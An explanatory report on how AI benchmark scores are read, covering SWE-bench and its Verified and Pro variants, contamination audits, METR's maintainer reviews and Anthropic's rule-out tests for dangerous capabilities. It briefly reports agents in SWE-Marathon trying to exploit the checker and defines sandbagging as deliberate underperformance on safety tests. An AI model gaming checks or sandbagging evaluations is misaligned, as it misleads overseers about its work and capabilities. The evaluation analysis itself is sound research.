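SWE-bench uses jobs that programmers had already done, mostly fixing bugs in working software, whereas mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specially for the test. Because each SWE-bench task is useful work, a score should be more direct evidence of a model's usefulness, though a fix can pass the benchmark's automated tests without satisfying the software's maintainers.

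### From a bug report to a score

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept 2,294 that the projects had accepted and that resolved an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. Each also had to come with at least one automated test that the old code failed and the new code passed.

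One of the tasks comes from scikit-learn, a library of machine learning tools. A user had reported that a tool called HuberRegressor crashed when its input consisted of true/false values, although a similar tool converted such values to numbers. The task works like this:

1. The harness gives the model the user's report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug.
2. The model writes a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove.
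3. The harness applies the patch and runs ten tests that the model hasn't seen. One of them feeds true/false values to HuberRegressor, which made the old code crash. The old code passed the other nine, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything.
4. The model gets credit only if the patched code passes all ten.

Anthropic's Claude 2 got credit for solving this issue. It wrote a new function to convert the values, although scikit-learn already had an input check that could do so with a small change. Jimenez and colleagues said the patch passed the tests but was less efficient than it could have been and might make the code less consistent.

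Most tasks were too hard for the models of the time. An average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' fix changed about 33 of them. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search tool chose the files it read, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the programmers had changed.

### The launch claims of 2023

Jimenez and colleagues wrote that higher scores would mark progress towards language models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They also made the stronger claim that solving the tasks requires "sophisticated skills and knowledge possessed by experienced software engineers". They called the benchmark "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments".

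The SWE-bench paper warned that running tests was not enough to guarantee reliable code, because models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's. But its results tables give the share of issues "resolved", a word that doesn't convey this limitation.

The SWE-bench paper was less cautious about contamination. Claude 2 did about as well on issues from 2023 (4.23%) as on older ones (4.87%), and the researchers took this as a promising sign that models were unlikely to "cheat" by remembering later versions of the code. But the 2023 figure rests on about ten solved tasks, too few to reveal much. Their plan to keep adding issues newer than the models' training data was a better safeguard.

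### The 500 tasks that OpenAI vouched for

By August 2024 the best system scored 20%, and OpenAI suspected that the benchmark understated what models could do. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user complained that scikit-learn ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

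OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators therefore had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or the issue didn't say clearly what was wanted. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators", and released them as SWE-bench Verified. It said the subset would measure more reliably whether models could solve real-world software issues.

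GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the full set. Verified was easier, with 196 tasks that a developer could finish in under 15 minutes and only 45 that would take more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if Verified left out impossible tasks.

OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks", because the tasks came from public projects. Verified's 500 tasks also stayed the same from then on, so it lacked the new issues that Jimenez and colleagues had counted on.

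### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

The best score had reached 74.9% by about August 2025 but rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting the scores, and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks, of three kinds:

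- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5% of the audited tasks).** One test required a function named get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct repair with any other name would fail.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** One set of tests covered three separate bugs, but the model had received a description of only one.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest of the benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam ended up with wrong answers in a similar way, because it kept the questions that models failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, so a model that solved only the other tasks would score 83.6%. The leading models in February scored less than three points below that.

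To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 rounds. Each model could reproduce some of the programmers' fixes or the wording of some issues. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled a later version of the software introducing that setting.

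In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul cites an even higher score on Verified, 93.9%. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 31, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. Either many of those tasks were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had information that wasn't in the issues.

This is good evidence that models had seen some of the answers. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark", because OpenAI published no estimate of how many points this exposure added.

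Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls the retirement a reversal, and OpenAI did reverse its position on the quality of the tests. It had vouched for the 500 tasks, but at least 82 of them had faults of the kind it had hired developers to find. OpenAI had already warned about contamination in 2024, and it now repeated the warning with examples. Both reasons were sound, since anyone can look up the tests that OpenAI quotes and see that they require things the issue doesn't mention. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

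### Patches that passed, and what maintainers thought of them

OpenAI's audit was mainly about good patches that failed the tests, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for bad patches that passed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models. These covered 95 Verified tasks from three of the 12 projects, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

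The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and approved only 68%. METR treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's approval rate by it, so 34% approval counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

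Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, like Claude 2's repair of HuberRegressor. Others broke something elsewhere in the code or didn't fix the reported problem at all. A score of 60% might support a claim about a programmer's work in these steps:

1. The model's patches passed the tests on 60% of the tasks.
2. Therefore it fixed 60% of the reported problems.
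3. Therefore the projects could have used its patches for 60% of the issues.
4. Therefore it can do much of a software engineer's job.

Passing the tests did not always mean that a patch had fixed the bug. A more general problem was that a patch could fix the bug and still not be usable, because maintainers also care about how a fix is written, which the tests don't check. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, this second problem is a failure of conceptualisation, because the benchmark's definition of a resolved issue left out part of what programmers mean by it, and adding more tasks would not have corrected the definition.

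METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. METR also found signs that approval was rising more slowly than scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when it counted only the models that were the best of their time.

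One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. But OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas many of METR's 31 patches were probably wrong. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard, since a patch can fix a bug and still not be good enough to accept.

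The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies a similar standard to later models, using criteria that maintainers of open-source projects helped to write. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These figures are weighted averages over many criteria, with zero for any patch that fails an essential one, so they aren't the share of patches a maintainer would accept. The tasks are also much larger than those in Verified. Cognition reports that models still struggle to work out what users want and to respect unstated constraints. It sells a coding agent, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses, though it does have a new benchmark to promote.

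### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI retired Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) noted in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. Their own 1,865 tasks needed changes averaging 107 lines across four files. They said that all of these tasks were "human-verified", and that the benchmark resisted contamination and captured real software development more faithfully.

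To protect against contamination, the benchmark took its public tasks from projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on the code. This deters only companies that worry about the licence, since the code is still on the web. As a stronger measure, the benchmark also included 276 tasks that nobody outside could see, built from private code bought from start-ups.

The best model on the public tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6%, when the best score on Verified was about 75%. Scores were lower still on the private code, where GPT-5 fell from 41.8% on the public tasks to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attributed the lower private scores to the difficulty of company software. Familiarity with the public projects could also explain part of the gap, and the comparison can't separate the two causes because the private tasks come from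 different projects.

OpenAI later reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen to 80.3%. Paul compares 93.9% on Verified with 77.8% on Pro and finds that the models rank in the same order on both. He thinks this suggests that benchmarks are better at ranking methods than at measuring abilities.

Pro has drawn the same criticisms as Verified, and one more. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests hardly checked the work. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests preserved a bug, so a model had to give a wrong answer to pass.

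Some months later, OpenAI did its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The engineers thought that weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, so some of Pro's scores were too high for a reason that the Verified audit had barely addressed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's recorded history.

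Some people suspected another motive. Sina's *双标?!* (2026), a Chinese news story whose title means "Double standards?!", points out that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on the test, and quotes the jibe that a sore loser was changing the exam. The LessWrong audit had described the same sort of faults in February, when OpenAI was still recommending Pro, so OpenAI did not invent them as an excuse in July, though the timing does look convenient. The recommendation is easier to criticise, because OpenAI had just learnt that careful screening by 93 developers had missed dozens of faulty tasks, and it endorsed Pro, which was built from the same kind of material, without a comparable audit.

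### Models that work for days

Faults in a test don't show that models lack the ability it was meant to measure. METR also estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

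The exact lengths are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Such errors could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

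The 2023 claim about progress was right. Models went from resolving 2% of the issues to resolving most of them, and they became far more practical and autonomous. The long-task results are also evidence against part of OpenAI's explanation for retiring Verified. Verified scores rose only six points in the six months before February 2026, while the length of task that models could finish was growing fast. By then, Verified scores probably understated progress more than they overstated it, because faulty tests held down the top scores and fewer than one task in ten would take a developer more than an hour.

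However, most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, so they partly share SWE-bench's limitations. Faisal adds that models still do worse than people on work that depends on judgement. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) set 20 very long jobs, and in June the leading agents completed fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of the attempts, the agents tried to exploit the checker or its surroundings instead of doing the work as intended. A benchmark with weaker checks might have counted some of those attempts as successes.

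## Dangerous-capability tests: when a low score was the reassuring result

AI companies run some tests that they hope their models will fail, unlike SWE-bench, which was built in the hope that models would eventually solve it. Before releasing a model, a company may want to show that the model couldn't help an amateur obtain a biological weapon, or take over the work of the company's own researchers. Testing for these abilities directly would be reckless or impossible, so the company tests for an easier skill that the dangerous ability would require. A model that lacks the easier skill presumably lacks the dangerous ability too.

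This is a necessity claim, and release decisions depend on it. Several AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set *capability thresholds* (dangerous levels of ability) and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. If ARC Prize was wrong to treat low scores as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, little harm followed, but a company that makes the same mistake about a dangerous ability may release a model without the safeguards it needs.

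### How a test rules out a danger

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One danger it covers is that AI could automate research, including AI research, so that technology advances faster than people can safely manage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which mainly assesses Claude Opus 4.6, describes a suite of research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The suite's designer chose a score of 0.6 as the cut-off. The argument for safety runs:

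1. The model scored below 0.6.
2. An AI equivalent to an entry-level researcher would score at least 0.6.
3. Therefore the model is not equivalent to an entry-level researcher.
4. Therefore it can't automate all of Anthropic's research.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the 0.6 that Anthropic called a "rule-out threshold", so this test could no longer rule the ability out. The model might still lack it, because a model can do well on small, well-defined projects without being able to decide which project is worth doing.

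Unlike most benchmarks, a rule-out test gives false reassurance when scores are too low. An awkward harness, a faulty answer key or *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, can lower scores, while contamination and shortcuts raise them and cause false alarms. Anthropic's evidence included 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, of which Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average (47%). Anthropic said human engineers had verified that the problems were solvable, but if some were among the faulty tasks that OpenAI reported in the same month, the model was better than its score suggested.

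### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic had already faced this problem with biology in 2025. In a controlled trial, some people planned how to acquire a biological weapon using only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic's cut-off was 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%.

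Opus 4's result was below the cut-off, but it had a margin of 13 points either way, so the range ran up to 76%. All the participants' plans still had critical failures. Although Anthropic hadn't shown that the model was dangerous, it gave Opus 4 its stronger set of safeguards because it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for them.

The trial was slow to repeat, and Anthropic didn't run it on Opus 4.6. That model already had the stronger safeguards, so Anthropic didn't need a new trial to decide whether to apply them. But the 2025 result can't set an upper limit on what a more capable model could do.

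A commentator quoted in *wunan's shortform* said that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were also close to saturation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and that the company gave very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of research. By the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research, biology and cyber risk could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most tasks in a second suite of AI research tests. Anthropic still judged the model far from able to automate the company's research, but admitted that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

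Anthropic's August 2026 report used a harder test, CoBench, which the blogger Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. Its best internal model scored 62.8%. But CoBench leaves out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably solve. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter, which kept scores low by design. The gap on CoBench is reassuring only if Anthropic allowed for the missing problems when it estimated 85%.

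### Surveys, trials and outside reviewers

Once the automated tests were exhausted, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought so. They said it couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. These are serious gaps that a suite of short, well-defined tasks would not reveal.

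The survey was still thin evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later survey, including what question people were asked and how long they spent answering it. Respondents' jobs also give them an interest in the answer, although it isn't obvious which way that would bias them.

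METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. That evidence is a good reason to believe the model was safe, but it can't replace a test before release, because outsiders could notice what the model failed to do only after Anthropic released it.

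A controlled trial is usually better evidence than a survey, but trials of how much AI helps programmers have become difficult to run. In a study comparing how long developers take with and without AI, METR (2026) found that more of them were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR believes this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the most reluctant to give it up. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. An estimate that is too low could lead a company to rule out rapid acceleration when it is in fact happening.

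Some of the expert judgement rested on even less evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by about 10% came from one interviewee.

Outside review adds independence, though reviewers may depend on the company for most of their facts. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its figures, but had much less chance to check the figures themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise noted that Anthropic's February case relied substantially on evidence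 the public couldn't see.

### A threshold that changed twice

While the evidence changed, so did the ability that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

| When Anthropic applied it | What would count as reaching the threshold | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Not reached |
| First Risk Report, February 2026 | Fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams | Not reached |
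| Policy of July 2026 | Doubling the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of AI | Not reached in August, reached in November |

The first change made the threshold much harder to reach, since a model could replace a junior researcher long before it could replace a large team of leading ones. The July version replaced a judgement about jobs with a measurable rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic would count the threshold as reached if it observed or expected overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists this policy change along with a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

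In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, it also said it was less confident in this assessment than before. One reason was that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was slightly below two. The company thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from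 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### METR's assessment of the speed-up

On 5 November METR published the results of a longer investigation. The staff involved, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted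 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, so the index shares some of the problems of the tests it was supposed to supplement.

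Readers can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's word alone because METR took no payment and could say that redactions had occurred. The public evidence by itself supports a marked acceleration much better than it supports the particular figure of two.

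Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the threshold had been crossed. She also worked out roughly how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

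Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them work faster speeds up algorithms by a smaller factor. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led Cotra to guess that AI was now multiplying labour by about ten. She found that this matched the multiple of about twelve that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. The match is weak confirmation because such reports have been unreliable, and the model's assumptions are very rough. But the calculation shows why doubling output per person falls far short of this threshold. On the same assumptions, if the median answer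 in February had been right and Opus 4.6 had doubled each researcher's output, overall progress would have been only about 20% faster.

Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

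### An early warning or a moved threshold

One reading of these events is that a passed test was only ever an early warning. If a test is easier than the dangerous task, a model that isn't dangerous will eventually score high on it. Anthropic's wording partly supports this reading. In August, before METR's assessment, Mowshowitz quotes the company as calling a doubling of progress "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". The threat it had in mind was a far more extreme acceleration, in which AI research compounds and delivers at least a thousandfold effective increase in scale within a year. Anthropic had therefore already given the threshold this milder meaning when it announced in November that it had reached it.

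But that wording came six months after Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark, so it can't show what Anthropic had meant by the earlier test. The term "rule-out threshold" is more relevant, though it appears in the same February report as the score. The best earlier evidence is Anthropic's 2025 decision on Opus 4. Anthropic didn't infer that the model was dangerous, which fits the early-warning reading, but it strengthened the safeguards once it could no longer rule the danger out. In 2026, when the capability in question was AI research, it turned to a staff survey and kept its judgement that the threshold hadn't been reached. It declined to infer danger, as it had in 2025, but its decision to carry on without new safeguards specific to the threshold was harder to reconcile with the earlier case.

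The other reading is that Anthropic reinterpreted the threshold when it became burdensome. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to modify or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The strongest evidence for this reading is that Anthropic replaced the entry-level researcher standard with a much more demanding one in the same month that its tests for the old standard stopped working. Mowshowitz writes that by August, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were saying that AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Under the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain why those answers didn't count, after relying on a unanimous "no" in February.

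The July change looks better. METR had complained in May that Anthropic had overlooked in its argument that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses that complaint, and a company looking for an excuse would hardly have chosen a threshold it could reach merely by expecting to reach it. Anthropic was also not clearly escaping a threshold it had already crossed in February, since none of the surveyed staff thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

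The November statement also fits the July wording, which counted expected progress as well as observed progress. It leaves open whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier on observed progress. The date matters because the company had said which protections it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work. In August Mowshowitz thought it was not close to completing all of them. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought possible, some of those protections were probably late.

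So the early-warning reading is right about what a high score proves, and it accurately describes the July 2026 threshold. But it doesn't explain why the entry-level standard disappeared. The second reading is a more plausible explanation for that, though the documents can't establish Anthropic's motive. The public statement issued with the August report was also firmer than the company's private doubts justified, and that didn't involve a change of definition.

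### What a commitment should say about a saturated test

A company that commits itself to a rule-out test should say beforehand what it will do if the model passes, because otherwise the commitment can't restrain it. With the cut-off at 0.6, a score of 0.5 had a clear meaning, but a score of 0.613 had no fixed consequence.

The simplest rule is to treat a danger as present until another test, named in advance, rules it out. Anthropic in effect did this with Opus 4. But the rule produces long false alarms, because good rule-out tests are much easier than the dangerous tasks. Opus 4.6 passed the research suite in February, but in November METR still found that AI couldn't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. If every passed test required the strictest safeguards, companies would also have a reason to choose tests that models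 take longer to pass, which would give less advance warning.

A graduated rule would avoid much of this. When a model passes the test, the company could apply inexpensive protections at once and set a deadline for finding a harder test. If it missed the deadline, the full safeguards would apply. The company should also decide in advance what a fallback survey will ask, whom it will ask and how many "yes" answers would be too many. Otherwise the company can choose the replacement evidence after seeing the results.

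Cut-offs should apply to the worrying end of the range, not to the best estimate. Under that rule, the biology trial would not have cleared Opus 4, because the top of the model's range was above the cut-off. Anthropic reached the same conclusion anyway. The rule would also have kept Anthropic from reporting in August that an estimate just below two meant a threshold had not yet been reached.

Companies also need to be able to correct a bad threshold. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, but he accepts that rules nobody may ever relax would have to be lenient from the start. A company could honour its thresholds and still correct them by applying any looser wording only to future models, and by continuing to publish its verdict under the old wording for models it has already tested. Under that rule, Anthropic could have adopted its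 new threshold in February and still said whether Opus 4.6 met the old one.

Some measures are less likely to saturate too early. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first can't reach its maximum until AI does all the research, so it should stay informative for as long as there is something to warn about. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check the figures. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety during METR's investigation, before METR had reached any conclusion. A commitment to outside checks should therefore specify who has the right to cancel them.

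## When a changed reading is legitimate

Anthropic's rule-out tests are the last of eight cases in which people read a score differently once models had reached it.

| Case | Launch claim | Hedges at the time | Who overstated | What prompted the later reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Sufficiency | "Would seem"; Hofstadter called his view speculation | Researchers, in a paper and a book | Deep Blue won by search |
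| Turing test | Sufficiency, for sustained questioning | Turing offered the 30% figure only as a forecast | Later readers, who made the forecast a pass mark | GPT-4.5 won, with help from a persona |
| Winograd schemas, GLUE, SuperGLUE | Sufficiency and necessity (Winograd); progress (the others) | A weaker claim about behaviour; a contest website that spoke of tracking progress | The Winograd paper; GLUE's name | Scores near 90%; evidence of shortcuts |
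| MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Sufficiency (MMLU and, more narrowly, HLE); a tool for oversight research (GPQA) | HLE's paper ruled out conclusions about research ability and AGI | The MMLU paper; HLE's name and publicity; companies; press | High MMLU scores; audits of the answer keys |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 | Sufficiency (2019); necessity (2026) | "Highly speculative"; "a moving target" | ARC Prize's publicity; OpenAI's president; press | o3 and GPT-6 Astra; signs of practice on similar puzzles |
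| FrontierMath | Progress, with a stronger phrase about understanding | Solving the problems is not the same as writing proofs | Press, about the low scores | AI solved open problems |
| SWE-bench | Progress, with a stronger phrase about engineers' skills | Passing tests does not guarantee good code | The paper, in part; OpenAI, when it vouched for Verified | Audits of the tests; leaked fixes; maintainers' reviews |
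| Rule-out tests | Necessity | In 2025 Anthropic treated a near-pass as lost reassurance, not proof of danger | Anthropic, in its August 2026 statement | Scores reached the cut-offs |

In every row the change followed a high score, so it is natural to suspect that somebody just didn't like the result.

### Three views of the changes

Some people think critics move the goalposts so that they never have to give machines credit. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They say hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" are dogma, not compelling science. Any single retreat may be sensible, but someone who always expects failure just beyond what machines can now do holds a position that no result could refute. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*,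 a friend of the writer suggests imagining today's models in 1995, when most people would have called them humanlike. Chen and colleagues also ask for "fair comparisons", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. That is reasonable, since we judge other people's intelligence by what they do.

Standards can be loosened as well as tightened. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that enthusiasts have redefined AGI too, as either the ability to do a large share of economically useful work or strong performance on benchmarks. Both definitions drop the generality that the term originally stood for.

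On another view, revising what a test means is ordinary science. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a cycle in which researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence for and against those conditions, narrow the inference to fit, and start again. They apply this to a 2017 contest in which 160 teams used surveys of about 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. No team did well. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs.

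The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which is far too many for so small a sample. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families also turned up things the survey had missed, such as one child's strong social network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore concluded only that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. No machine had succeeded at the task, so a wish to deny machines credit can't explain the revision.

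A third group holds that the launch claims never had any support, so a critic who rejects one after a model passes hasn't changed the standard. The review of 445 benchmark papers supports this view. *Measuring what matters*, the project's own summary, reports that only about half of the benchmarks came with a justification that they measured what they were supposed to. Ulurmak and Kurban add that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Marcus makes the general point: "Benchmark success per se does not entail general intelligence."

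That is true, but evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. If high scores on a test are no evidence of an ability, as the third view holds, then low scores on the same test may be no evidence that the ability is missing. Holders of this view don't always accept that consequence, and many people readily cited the low scores.

### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose that one AI system in ten has some ability, and that a system with the ability passes a test for it 90% of the time. What a pass means then depends on how many systems pass without the ability. Call that share *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system that passes has the ability is

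(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

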